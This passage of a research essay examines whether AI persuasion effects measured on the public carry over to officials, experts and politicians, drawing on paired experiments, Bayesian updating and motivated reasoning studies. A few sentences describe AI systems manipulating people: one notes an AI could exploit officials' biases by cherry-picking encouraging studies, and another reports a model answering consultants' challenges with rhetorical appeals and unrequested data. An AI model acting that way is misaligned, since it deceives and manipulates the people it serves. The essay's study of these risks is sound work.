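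Gaps also cluster among treatments that worked because larger effects make gaps easier to detect. If officials always moved 60% as far as the public, the gap would be 4 points for a treatment that moved the public by 10 points, but only 0.4 points, which is hard to detect, for one that moved it by 1. AI persuasion is among the stronger treatments, so Kertzer's 12% probably underestimates how often officials would respond differently from the public to a chatbot. The 43% figure may be too high, and it rests on only 28 treatments. Neither figure shows which group moved further.

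Guntermann and Lenz cite a study by Steven Rosenzweig of candidates who support political violence. The public expected voters to reject such candidates, while elites, if anything, thought the violence might help them.

### Polls, sanctions and military strikes

Later experiments are more informative than many in Kertzer's collection because their treatments clearly affected people. Between November 2022 and January 2023, researchers asked 253 US executive branch staff members and 1,004 members of the American public whether the United States should increase its sanctions on Russia. Some participants, chosen at random, learned that 80% of the public supported an increase. Peez reports in *Elite-Public Gaps on Salient Foreign Policy Issues* that this raised support by 15.6 percentage points among the public and 8.3 points among staffers.

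The poll increased support for more sanctions about half as much among staffers as among the public, but staffers' support also had less room to rise. Without the poll, 68.0% of staffers already supported more sanctions, compared with 54.8% of the public. As a share of those who did not already support more sanctions, the increases are noticeably closer, at about 26% for staffers and about 35% for the public.

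Peez and Bethke (2023), in *Does Public Opinion on Foreign Policy Affect Elite Preferences?*, give this ceiling as one reason the staffers moved less than elites in other studies. They add that sanctions were a prominent issue at the time, and that staffers may have already known what the public thought. If so, public opinion may have influenced them before the experiment began, and the small effect does not mean that they ignore it. An AI's arguments could likewise have little effect on an official who had accepted them years earlier.

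Chance could also explain the gap. If half of each group saw the poll, the 7.3-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, by a rough calculation. The result is still slight evidence that staffers respond less than the public. When Peez matched the staffers with members of the public who resembled them, the gaps shrank, which fits Kertzer's explanation.

Polls can also sway officials on graver decisions, such as whether to use nuclear weapons. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog, 2025) describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and on British and American government employees in policy roles, which varied the level of public support for a nuclear strike in a realistic scenario. *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (Peace Research Center Prague, 2025) reports that public support made these policymakers significantly more willing to endorse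 using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. The experiment included only policymakers, so it cannot show whether the public would have responded more strongly.

A poll is an unusual kind of persuasion, though, because politicians need to know what voters want. It gives them a reason to change their position even if their opinion of the policy stays the same. Ordinary citizens don't have to please voters, so the two groups might move equally far for different reasons. A chatbot that argued about the merits of sanctions would give politicians only some of the reasons that a poll does.

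At least one comparison found larger effects among experts. *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy* (Scholten and Zhirkov, 2025) ran the same experiment on 147 employees of the US State Department and 985 members of the public. Each person saw six pairs of imaginary countries and chose which country in each pair it would be more justifiable to attack. This was a conjoint experiment, in which the researchers randomly varied six features of each country to measure how much weight people gave to each feature. The features included whether the country was a democracy, whether it was an American ally and how much it traded with the United States.

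Both groups were less willing to attack democracies and allies. Almost all the effects were larger among the State Department employees, and the overall difference between the groups would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Only the employees were significantly less willing to attack countries that traded heavily with the United States.

Education seems to explain some of this. Within the public sample, graduates gave more weight to democracy, as did people who were less ethnocentric, meaning less inclined to put their own group first. All the employees had been to college, compared with 46% of the public, and they were less ethnocentric on average. Reweighting the public sample by these traits would therefore have moved the forecast in the right direction, though Scholten and Zhirkov present the traits as only a partial explanation.

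Differences in attention could also explain part of the gap. The researchers recruited the employees through LinkedIn advertisements and the public through Lucid, a commercial survey marketplace. If a fifth of the Lucid participants had clicked at random, every effect in that group would have shrunk by about a fifth. Caring more about whether a country is a democracy is also different from being easy to persuade, and an expert with strong, settled criteria might be harder to argue out of them.

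### Politicians' errors of judgement

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, tested serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found them at least as prone to common reasoning mistakes as other people, despite their experience in office. Two of the researchers explain in Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018) that the politicians did the tasks on tablets and laptops during hour-long face-to-face interviews. This rules out a common worry about research on elites, that an assistant filled in the survey. Several thousand citizens answered the same questions online.

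One task used a famous puzzle about a disease outbreak, in which people choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble with the same average result. Half of them see the outcomes described as lives saved and half as lives lost. The numbers are the same either way, but people choose the gamble more often when they read about lives lost.

In another task, people chose between two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% budget deficit and the other with 5% growth and a 5% deficit. The researchers varied which plan they presented as the existing policy. In a third task, people decided whether to extend a government loan programme that had lost money. The researchers varied the size of the loss and whether an election was a month away with reporters asking for an answer.

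The study's *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"* contain the data for this table. The second row is calculated from the shares who chose whichever plan was the existing policy.

| What the researchers changed | Shift among politicians (pp) | Shift among citizens (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Describing outcomes as losses: share taking the gamble | +39 | +35 |
| Presenting the 3% plan as existing policy: share choosing it | +35 | +28 |
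| Raising the loss from $50 million to $200 million: share extending the programme | −5 | −2 |
| Adding an election and reporters: share extending the programme | −5 | −2 |

The first two rows are good evidence for premise 2, and Guntermann and Lenz's objection largely doesn't apply to them because the treatments clearly worked on both groups. Politicians moved slightly further than citizens, but the difference is small enough that it could be chance. But these are well-known biases that affect almost everyone. Guntermann and Lenz expected such treatments to show few gaps between the groups, so they also checked the results excluding those treatments.

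The study's most quoted result is that, overall, 84% of politicians voted to put another $100 million into the failing loan programme, compared with 71% of citizens. The researchers interpret this as the sunk-cost fallacy, the habit of persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it. But this is a difference in how often the two groups chose to continue, not in how they responded to a treatment. Varying the size of the loss, the treatment that bears on sunk costs, had no detectable effect on either group.

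The politicians may also have had a sensible reason to vote for the extension. In the scenario, officials predict that it will recover both the earlier loss and the new money. Anyone who believes that prediction should vote for the extension, and politicians may trust such predictions more than citizens do. If so, the result reflects politicians' trust in official advice more than their reasoning.

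The researchers also compared politicians with citizens of similar age and the same gender, which is close to the reweighting described earlier. In most cases the differences stayed about the same, so age and gender explain little of them. In Kertzer's and Peez's work, by contrast, a fuller adjustment made the gaps smaller. How well reweighting works depends on which traits researchers choose, and they can only choose traits that someone has measured.

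The governing Conservatives held 54% of the seats in Canada's House of Commons but made up only 22% of the Canadian politicians in the second round of interviews, which included the loan and economic plan tasks. About two-thirds of the politicians who completed the loan task were Belgian. The results come from legislators who agreed to give researchers an hour of their time, which senior ministers probably rarely do.

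### Principles and party advantage

When politicians have something to gain, they may be less principled than they claim to be. *Elitism versus Populism* (Bram, 2025) reports five experiments on about 300 American state legislators, 900 local policymakers and 1,800 members of the public. Local officials gave more democratic answers than the public did to abstract questions, such as whether a majority has a duty to respect the rights of a minority. Decades of earlier surveys had found the same.

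Bram then asked about specific policies that would weaken the other party. Three of the experiments varied only whether the participant's own party was in the majority. Politicians and the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. The tendency was strongest among committed ideologues, politicians in highly competitive districts, and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening.

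Two further experiments measured what people would give up to oppose such policies. Local officials seemed to care more about their party winning the next presidential election than about opposing a ban on their political rivals. But they cared more about fair elections than about their own salaries.

This supports premise 2, since holding office did not make people respond less to their party's interests. It also means researchers cannot learn how officials would respond to a persuasive AI just by asking them. An official might sincerely say that they follow the evidence and ignore clever rhetoric, but still behave much like everyone else on a specific question, as Bram's politicians did after saying they respected minority rights.

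### From scenarios to conversations

None of these experiments had a persuader who could respond to participants. A typical treatment was a sentence about a poll, a changed word in a puzzle or a feature of an imaginary country. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI, by contrast, responded to whatever the other person wrote. The experiments in which Danish politicians had to interpret evidence against their own views come closer to persuasion, but the evidence was fixed in advance.

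Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby (2018) found that newspaper opinion pieces persuaded both elites and the public, and that the public's views moved slightly more. Their study is probably the best precedent for AI persuasion among the paired experiments in Kertzer's collection, because the articles made a real case for a policy. Unlike an opinion piece, though, a chatbot can find out which part of its case a reader doubts.

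The paired experiments make it unlikely that officials would be immune to treatments that strongly affect the public, but they are much less useful for predicting the size of the effect. The staffers in Peez's experiment moved about half as far as the public, the politicians in Sheffer and colleagues' moved about as far, and the State Department employees in Scholten and Zhirkov's showed larger effects. Multiplying the 13 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured by any one of these ratios would give a precise but poorly supported estimate.

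Conversation also makes officials and the public harder to compare. In a conventional paired experiment both groups read the same words, but chatbot conversations will differ with the participants even if researchers give the model the same instructions. A trade negotiator would raise objections that a crowd-worker would not think of, and the model might answer them well, answer them badly or invent something. If the negotiators changed their views less than the crowd-workers, researchers would need to read the transcripts to find out whether the negotiators had resisted the same arguments or heard worse ones.

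## What expertise does to a person's openness to argument

The first half of premise 3 is that expertise does not cancel the effect of AI persuasion. The evidence is indirect, because there seems to be no published experiment in which a persuasive AI argued with experts about their own subject. The available evidence suggests that knowledge makes people somewhat harder to persuade but far from immune, and that expertise in one subject protects them much less in another.

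Expertise could, in theory, make a person either harder or easier to persuade. Experts usually hold firmer beliefs, remember the standard replies to an argument and notice errors that others miss. But they can also follow technical arguments that most people can't, so a good one has a better chance of changing their minds. People who are used to being right about one subject may also trust their judgement too much on others.

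### Receiving an argument and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller distinguished receiving a message from accepting it in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A person receives a message when they notice and understand it, and accepts it when they let it change their opinion. Well-informed people receive more political messages, but they accept fewer of those that conflict with their existing views because they are better at recognising the conflict.

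chance that a message changes someone's mind = chance of receiving it × chance of accepting it once received

Suppose that people who know little about an issue receive 20% of the messages about it and accept 90% of those, so 18% of all the messages change their minds. People with moderate knowledge might receive 60% and accept 60% of those, which gives 36%. Experts might receive 95% but accept only 20% of those, which gives 19%. With these invented numbers, people with moderate knowledge are the easiest to persuade.

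A conversation with a chatbot makes people more likely to receive the message, which is the first part of the calculation. Paid participants have to read the messages in order to reply, and the model can explain a point again if they don't follow it. If everyone in the example received 95% of the messages, the three results would be about 86%, 57% and 19%. Knowledge would then only reduce persuasion, and experiments on the public would overestimate the effect on experts. Very technical arguments might be an exception, because a beginner might not understand them even after repeated explanation.

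People can also reject a message because of who sent it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Information suggesting that the model was politically biased made it less persuasive. An official who knows which government or company controls a chatbot might discount its arguments in the same way.

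An AI may still persuade people who know that it intends to. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. When the researchers told participants this aim in advance, belief still fell by 9.1 points. That was about 1.8 points less than in the ordinary version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### A worked example of updating

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining old beliefs with new evidence, shows more exactly how expertise could help or hinder persuasion. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, use it as their benchmark for how a rational official would respond to a study:

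new view = old view + k × (message − old view)

k = (reader's uncertainty)² ÷ [(reader's uncertainty)² + (message's uncertainty)²]

The weight k ranges from 0, for a reader who ignores the message, to 1, for one who adopts it completely. Uncertainty here is a standard deviation, so a larger number means a less confident reader or a less reliable message.

Suppose a message supports a position 20 points from the reader's view and has an uncertainty of 20. A lay reader whose uncertainty is also 20 has a k of 400 ÷ (400 + 400) = 0.5, so they move 10 points. An expert with an uncertainty of 10 has a k of 100 ÷ (100 + 400) = 0.2, so they move 4 points.

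| Reader | Reader's uncertainty | Message's uncertainty | k | Movement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay reader | 20 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Expert who cannot check the argument | 10 | 20 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Expert who verifies the argument | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Expert who finds serious errors in it | 10 | 40 | 0.06 | 1 |

The expert who can verify the argument changes their view as much as the lay reader does, because checking it halves the message's uncertainty. An expert who finds serious errors barely changes their view. Being able to check arguments therefore makes experts more selective about which arguments persuade them, while confidence alone makes them harder to persuade whether the argument is good or bad.

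The example assumes that the argument is new to the reader. An expert who took it into account years ago should not change their view at all, even if the argument is sound.

It also covers only one message. Four independent messages of the same quality would have a combined uncertainty of 10. The lay reader would then move 16 points and the expert who cannot check them would move 10, so the expert would move 63% as far as the lay reader, up from 40% with one message. A steady supply of new evidence can gradually persuade a confident expert. But claims from a single chatbot are rarely independent, because the same slant may affect all of them, and a reader who overlooks this will move too far.

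### Knowledge and prior attitude in the AI experiments

The most relevant figures on issue knowledge come from a large AI persuasion experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. The AI beat human persuaders by 7.0 points among participants at the 25th percentile of knowledge and by 5.4 points among those at the 75th.

These figures measure the AI's lead over human persuaders, not its total effect. If human persuaders moved less informed people by 7 points and better-informed people by 8.6, the AI's total effect would be 14 points in both groups. If they moved the better-informed group by 4 points instead, the AI's total effect on that group would be 9.4. Both cases fit the reported leads, so we cannot tell from the leads whether knowledge made people harder for the AI to persuade.

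Starting attitudes made a larger difference. The AI's lead was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of agreement with the proposal and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people who already agree have less room to move. The pattern also fits the Bayesian formula, in which a message further from the reader's view produces a larger shift if k stays the same.

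*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a smaller experiment with voice conversations, measured the effect of the AI itself and found a similar pattern in two of its three versions. People who initially disagreed with the AI moved more when it argued that something had not gone far enough, or when it had no instruction to take a side. When it argued that something had gone too far, initial disagreement made no detectable difference. Disagreeing with an AI at first therefore gives little protection against being persuaded by it, at least among people with ordinary levels of commitment.

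*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found no sign that knowledge makes people harder to persuade. Some earlier work on political persuasion had suggested that it would, and the researchers expected the same. Models instructed to argue one side shifted attitudes by more than 10 percentage points compared with models given no such instructions. The researchers detected no difference in persuasion by people's news consumption, interest in politics or familiarity with language models.

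This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The standard error for the difference in effect between two halves of a sample is roughly twice that for the overall effect, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. People who follow the news also don't necessarily know a policy in detail. Hackenburg and colleagues' better-informed participants may not have had expert knowledge either, since someone can know more about a policy than three-quarters of a paid panel and still know far less than the official who runs it.

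*Just the Facts* supports the idea that real experts would respond less because they already know most of what an AI could tell them. When researchers barred the model from using evidence and reasoned counterargument, its effect fell sharply. No other change reduced the effect nearly as much. A version that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade still lowered belief by 11.6 points.

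### How policy professionals respond to evidence

Vivalt and Coville tested how people who work on government programmes respond to new research. Between 2017 and 2019 they surveyed 400 people, either by video call or at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers or policy practitioners (operational staff at aid agencies). Vivalt and Coville also ran the experiment on paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which makes it a paired experiment.

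Participants estimated how much a programme such as free school meals would raise school enrolment, and showed how sure they were by spreading probability over a range of possible effects. They then saw results from two invented studies that were either better or worse than they had predicted, and estimated again. Vivalt and Coville used these estimates to calculate each person's k.

Policymakers initially expected larger effects than researchers did and were surer of their estimates, although they reported knowing less about the programmes. By the Bayesian formula, surer people should change their estimates less, but the policymakers tended to change theirs more than the researchers did. How confident an official sounds may therefore be a poor guide to how persuadable they are. Familiarity with the evidence seems to be a better guide, since people who knew the research well typically changed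 their estimates less.

Policymakers also responded much like the Mechanical Turk workers. Among people who saw disappointing results, average k was 0.03 lower for policymakers than for the workers, compared with 0.16 lower for practitioners and 0.13 lower for researchers. But there were few policymakers, and by a rough calculation the 95% confidence interval for their difference runs from −0.21 to 0.14, so they could have been as resistant as the practitioners.

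Vivalt and Coville found that policymakers, practitioners and researchers all tended to give good news more weight than bad news and to pay too little attention to how precise a result was. They detected no significant differences between the groups in these biases. They calculated that after six studies, a typical participant would expect a programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, while a perfect Bayesian would expect 4.1, and that the participant would be too sure of their estimate. An AI system could exploit both biases by choosing the most encouraging studies and not mentioning how small they were.

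The participants took some account of uncertainty. When 308 of them decided how to divide real money between programmes and further research, stronger results for cash transfers raised the share they gave to those programmes by 7.1 percentage points. Seeing wide confidence intervals lowered it by 8.4 points.

The individual measurements were noisy, and only 55% of the calculated values of k fell between 0 and 1. Many participants had also chosen to attend a week-long workshop on evaluating programmes, so they may have been unusually willing to learn from research. Participants saw the evidence as a bar chart, with nobody arguing for it, so the study measured how officials respond to facts, which are only part of what a persuasive chatbot provides.

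Experiments on elected and local officials also found that evidence changes their views. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and found that mayors would pay to learn evaluation results and updated their beliefs after learning them. The mayors valued larger studies more, which fits Vivalt and Coville's finding that participants took better account of precision when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment in which strong evidence shifted American local officials' attitudes.

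Officials also care where evidence comes from. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024), policymakers chose between programmes. They would accept a programme whose effect on enrolment was 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it, and would accept a similar reduction if the research came from their own country. A chatbot has no local standing of its own, but it could quote someone who has it.

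### Training and politically charged numbers

Professional training might protect people from being misled by how evidence is presented. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) tested this in an online survey of 2,878 staff at the World Bank and the Department for International Development (DfID), then Britain's foreign aid ministry.

Participants read a small table of results that was easy to misread. In a version with made-up numbers, 200 people who use a skin cream get better and 100 get worse, while 100 people who don't use it get better and 25 get worse. Only 67% of the cream's users improved, compared with 80% of the others, but the cream can seem to work because the largest number in the table is for users who improved.

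Some of the staff saw numbers about a skin cream, while others saw the same numbers presented as a study of whether raising the minimum wage increases the incomes of the poorest 40%. In the skin cream group, 65% read the table correctly, compared with only 45% in the minimum wage group, which is worse than guessing.

Staff with economics degrees read the numbers more accurately overall, but Banuri and colleagues found no sign that the minimum-wage version affected them less. Working on poverty did not seem to reduce the topic's effect either.

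Political views explain part of this. When the data showed incomes falling after a minimum-wage rise, the strongest supporters of equality were 6.3 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than people with neutral views. When the data showed incomes rising, the strongest supporters of income differences were 7.2 points less likely. But the whole sample was also less accurate on the minimum-wage question than on the skin-cream question, by 17 points when incomes rose and 24 when they fell. Bias towards a preferred answer should have raised accuracy among people whose views the data supported, so the minimum-wage question was probably harder for other reasons too. For instance, only the skin-cream description explained why people who get a treatment have to be compared with people who don't.

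The same staff also answered a version of the disease puzzle that Sheffer and colleagues gave to politicians. When the question described lives saved, 22% chose the gamble, compared with 65% when it described deaths. This 43-point gap is slightly smaller than in the original experiment on students. If changing a few words can move officials this much, an AI that chooses its wording carefully might persuade them without having better evidence than its opponents.

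Discussing a question with a colleague may reduce some errors. At a retreat, 81 DfID economists answered both questions alone and later in pairs. Accuracy on the minimum-wage table rose by 12%, but the pairs were no less sensitive to the wording of the disease puzzle. The economists had already seen the questions once, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

### Strategic judgement and overconfidence

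Experience in office could protect people from persuasion, even though knowledge of a policy does not. Hafner-Burton and colleagues reviewed experiments on strategic games, in which players do best if they can predict what others will do. One measure counts the steps of reasoning a player takes, such as "she expects me to expect this". In their own research, American political and business leaders scored higher than ordinary samples, mostly because nearly all the leaders made some attempt to think strategically.

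An official with this habit might ask who benefits from an argument before considering whether it is right. That should help the official resist persuasion by a foreign government's or lobbyist's chatbot. It might help much less with an assistant supplied by the official's own department, because the official may not think of it as serving anyone's interests.

The review also describes how poorly expertise can carry over to other tasks. World-class Go players easily beat novices at Go, but did only slightly better than novices at a closely related game with the same board and different scoring rules. Experienced Chinese managers outperformed students in a simulation of economic planning, especially in decisions like those they made at work. A general's skill in judging arguments about logistics might therefore help little in judging one about vaccine supply.

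Overconfidence could make this worse. Hafner-Burton and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 5,000 experts in many fields who tended to overstate how precise their estimates were, even on their own subjects. In the Bayesian example, a reader who believes their uncertainty is 10 when it is really 20 moves 4 points instead of the correct 10. Overconfidence would make that reader resist good arguments as well as bad ones.

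Later experiments do not support all of the 2013 review, which concluded that experienced elites are less prone to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The DfID and World Bank staff, and the politicians whom Sheffer and colleagues tested, were still strongly affected by whether a question mentioned gains or losses. Sensitivity to wording is not quite the same as loss aversion, but the results make it less likely that experience generally protects against errors of judgement.

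### Whether experts would catch false claims

Members of the public in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments largely could not tell true claims from false ones, and they felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims just as often as from accurate ones.

A specialist should be better at spotting errors, because someone who knows the unemployment rate will notice a wrong figure immediately. Specialists may also notice what a selective account leaves out. Catching a few errors could make them doubt everything else the AI says. In the Bayesian example, the expert would then treat the message as more uncertain and move about 1 point instead of 4.

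In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues gave 46 dermatology physicians multiple-choice questions in their own field. Each physician answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Overall, the AI's help raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

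An apparently relevant citation from the AI often persuaded the physicians to give up a correct answer. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have read the source more generously, and the wrong answers that had a plausible source may have been harder to reject even without one. Still, the physicians were answering questions about their own specialty, and most had at least four years' experience after training. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a similar finding by Umerenkov and colleagues that AI-written explanations increased physicians'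 agreement with a diagnosis despite containing errors.

The AI in the dermatology study did not argue back. A limited search of research preprints up to early December 2026 found no experiment that measured how far a language model could change the views of scientists, forecasters or judges by arguing with them. The closest case is a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 on business problems. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that when the consultants challenged the model's analysis, it argued harder, appealing to credibility, logic and emotion. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that it gave them large amounts of data and analysis they had not asked for.

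These accounts describe what the model did, not how far the consultants' opinions moved. They do suggest a problem with relying on experts to question an AI, because each objection can lead it to make more claims that need checking. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI already made about 37 checkable claims in a typical 14-minute conversation. At a minute per claim, an expert would need 37 minutes to check them.

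Policy arguments also include claims outside a policymaker's expertise. A trade official might spot a false tariff figure at once but miss a false claim about shipping insurance in the same message.

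## Motivated reasoning among politicians and officials

Premise 3 also requires that political motives do not cancel the effect of AI persuasion. A politician can understand an argument and have reasons not to accept it, such as a manifesto promise, a voting record or an angry party. In experiments, politicians misread unwelcome facts about as much as voters do, and more when they have to defend an answer. But they have accepted unwelcome findings from experts, so political motives probably weaken persuasion without preventing it.

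Following Ziva Kunda, psychologists who study motivated reasoning distinguish accuracy goals from directional goals. A person with an accuracy goal wants to reach the right conclusion, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants to reach a conclusion they chose in advance. People with directional goals still can't believe anything they like, because they need a case that seems reasonable to them. They tend to build one by looking hard for flaws in unwelcome evidence and accepting welcome evidence without much checking.

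Ordinary voters also engage in motivated reasoning, so the effects measured in AI persuasion experiments already include their resistance to unwelcome arguments. It is a problem for applying those results to politicians only if politicians do it more than the public, or in different circumstances. Christensen's (2018) dissertation, *Let's look at the facts*, which draws on several experiments with Danish politicians, gives reasons to expect a difference in either direction. Policymakers could be more biased than voters because they know a lot about politics and care passionately about their views, but the real consequences of their mistakes could also make them more careful.

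### A table with one right answer

The Danish researchers emailed all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors, who run schools, elder care and other local services. In late 2014, 889 councillors took part in an experiment on elder care. Two years later, 2,109 members of the public took part in the same experiment through an online survey panel.

Participants first answered three questions about whether public or private organisations should provide public services, an issue Danish parties have argued about for more than two decades. They then saw how many satisfied and dissatisfied clients each of two elder care suppliers had, and said which supplier performed better. Participants had to work out percentages to answer correctly, as with the skin-cream table that Banuri and colleagues used. One supplier had satisfied 83% of its clients and the other about 75%.

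Some participants, chosen at random, saw the suppliers labelled A and B, while others saw the same numbers with one supplier labelled municipal and the other private. The researchers also varied which supplier came out ahead, so the right answer suited some people's politics and contradicted other people's. Political attitudes made a large difference to who got the answer right when the labels were political, but no clear difference when they were neutral.

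Another group saw the political labels and knew in advance that they would have to justify their answer. The table shows the estimated share of correct answers among people with the strongest views.

| Group | Right answer suited them | Right answer contradicted them | Gap (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 92% | 57% | 35 |
| Public | 83% | 32% | 51 |
| Politicians who had to justify their answer | 98% | 44% | 54 |
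| Public who had to justify their answer | 81% | 47% | 34 |

When they didn't have to justify their answers, politicians were right more often than the public, whether or not the correct answer suited them. The gap in accuracy between when the correct answer suited them and when it didn't was also smaller for politicians than for the public, although that difference could be due to chance. Lee, Nyhan, Reifler and Flynn describe a similar pattern in *More Accurate, but No Less Polarized* (2021), which compares the factual beliefs of government officials and the public.

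Even if politicians and citizens with the same attitude are equally biased, politicians will misread unwelcome evidence more often on average because a larger share of them hold extreme views. In a companion experiment, about a quarter of the councillors expressed the strongest possible support for public provision, and councillors' views varied more than citizens' did.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that someone was reasoning towards a preferred conclusion. Suppose a councillor thinks, before seeing the table, that the municipal supplier is 80% likely to be the better one. The councillor reads such tables correctly 75% of the time, which is about how often councillors in the companion experiment did so with neutral labels. Now the councillor's arithmetic favours the private supplier:

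odds that the private supplier is better = (20 ÷ 80) × (75 ÷ 25) = 0.75, or a chance of about 43%

This councillor should still bet on the municipal supplier even if their only goal is accuracy. The Danish researchers thought motivated reasoning was the more likely explanation because they had told participants to judge only by the information shown. But people may not fully follow that instruction, and this experiment alone can't distinguish wishful thinking from a reasonable use of past experience.

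### Having to defend an answer

The results for people who had to justify their answers are better evidence of directional goals. These participants knew they would have to write an argument suitable for discussion with someone who thought the other supplier was better. The researchers expected this to reduce bias in both groups, as it had in earlier studies of ordinary people.

It seems to have narrowed the gap among the public, from 51 points to 34, although that fall could be due to chance. Among politicians, the gap rose from 35 points to 54. The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant and remained so after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and education.

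The politicians do not seem to have put in less effort. In a separate experiment, 718 councillors and 1,063 members of the public clicked on boxes to read about the performance of two schools. Having to justify their answer made councillors read for 21% longer and members of the public for about 15% longer. More careful reading should make people rely more on the table and less on what they expected, so a councillor who only wanted to be right should have become less biased.

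Reweighting the public sample would also have given the wrong forecast here. Politicians are more interested in politics than most people, so a researcher might give extra weight to the most politically interested members of the public. Those people's bias fell most when they had to justify an answer, so the researcher would have forecast a large reduction in politicians' bias, but it increased.

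Experience may explain the difference. The requirement had no detectable effect on councillors who had first won office a year earlier, but it increased bias among those who had served for at least five years. The experienced politicians also argued differently, citing the satisfaction figures when the figures suited them and otherwise turning more often to considerations such as fairness or staff training. Voters and parties punish politicians who change their minds, so a politician may learn to treat any demand for reasons as a demand to defend a position. The researchers did not design the experiment to test this, and councillors who stay in office may have differed from the others from the start.

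Most AI persuasion experiments resemble the justification condition because participants state a view and then discuss it with a chatbot that disagrees. This format may make ordinary participants more open-minded but experienced politicians more defensive. If so, results from the public overstate how much an openly argumentative chatbot could persuade a long-serving minister. A chatbot that summarises a report without asking the minister to defend a position might avoid this problem.

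Not all accountability has this effect. The Danish researchers cite an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler in which American state legislators received letters warning that false statements could damage their reputations and electoral chances. Fact-checkers were then less likely to rate those legislators' statements as inaccurate. Unlike the Danish task, in which people were asked to win an argument, the letters gave legislators a reason to be accurate.

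### Whether more evidence overcomes the bias

Recent AI models make dozens of factual claims in one conversation, so it matters whether the number of claims alone can overcome a politician's resistance. Earlier research on voters by Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson had suggested that it might, because people reach a point where they can no longer ignore information that contradicts their views.

The companion experiment tested this idea on 954 Danish councillors and 1,006 citizens. They compared a public and a private provider of rehabilitation services using one, three or five sets of results. The same provider did better in every set by about the same margin, so participants who saw more sets had more evidence for the same conclusion.

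When the private provider was better, the accuracy gap between the politicians whom this suited most and least grew from 28 points with one set of results to 50 points with five. The gap grew by a similar amount when the public provider was better, but that increase could be due to chance. Most of the change came from politicians who liked the answer. Their accuracy rose from about 77% to 92%, while accuracy among those who disliked it changed little. Adding evidence had no clear effect among citizens, but the researchers could not show that citizens and politicians responded differently.

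Several explanations are possible. Contradictory evidence may be more uncomfortable when there is more of it, which would give people a stronger motive to explain it away. People may also fall back on what they already believe because five sets of figures are too much to work through quickly. A longer task also gives skilled reasoners more material to justify the answer they prefer.

This suggests that a long list of facts from an AI may do more to reassure politicians who already agree than to convert those who don't. But five sets of similar statistics are very different from the varied claims in a conversation. A chatbot can try another kind of argument if one fails, and it can explain the percentages if a councillor misreads a table. The Danish experiment also measured whether politicians read the evidence correctly, which they can do without changing their view of privatisation.

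Politicians can also accept the facts but change which ones they treat as important. In another experiment by Christensen and colleagues, left-leaning politicians generally treated academic results as less important than pupils' well-being, but they gave academic results priority when evidence showed public schools outperforming private schools on them. An AI that only supplied accurate statistics could not easily counter this, because the politicians had not made a factual mistake.

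### Politicians who followed the evidence

American experiments are more encouraging about politicians' openness to evidence. In a national survey for *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (*American Political Science Review*), Lee (2021) showed local and state policymakers established expert findings. The findings concerned three policy debates, chosen so that some would be more welcome to Republicans and others to Democrats. Lee compared policymakers who saw the evidence with those who did not, and compared the same people's answers before and after seeing it.

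In both comparisons, policymakers moved towards the expert findings, whether or not the findings suited their politics. They changed their policy preferences as well as their factual beliefs. AI persuasion experiments usually measure support for a policy, which is closer to these preferences than to what the Danish task measured.

In *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024) reran Lee's published code and reproduced the results with a few minor inconsistencies. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but it does not show that a new group of policymakers would respond the same way.

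A smaller experiment, which its researchers describe in Good Authority, had a similar result with 232 elected mayors, councillors, county commissioners and school board members. The officials read strong or weak evidence about policies such as rent control, cash assistance and stand-your-ground laws, which let people use force in self-defence without first trying to retreat. Strong evidence came from several large studies, and weak evidence from an anecdote or one small study.

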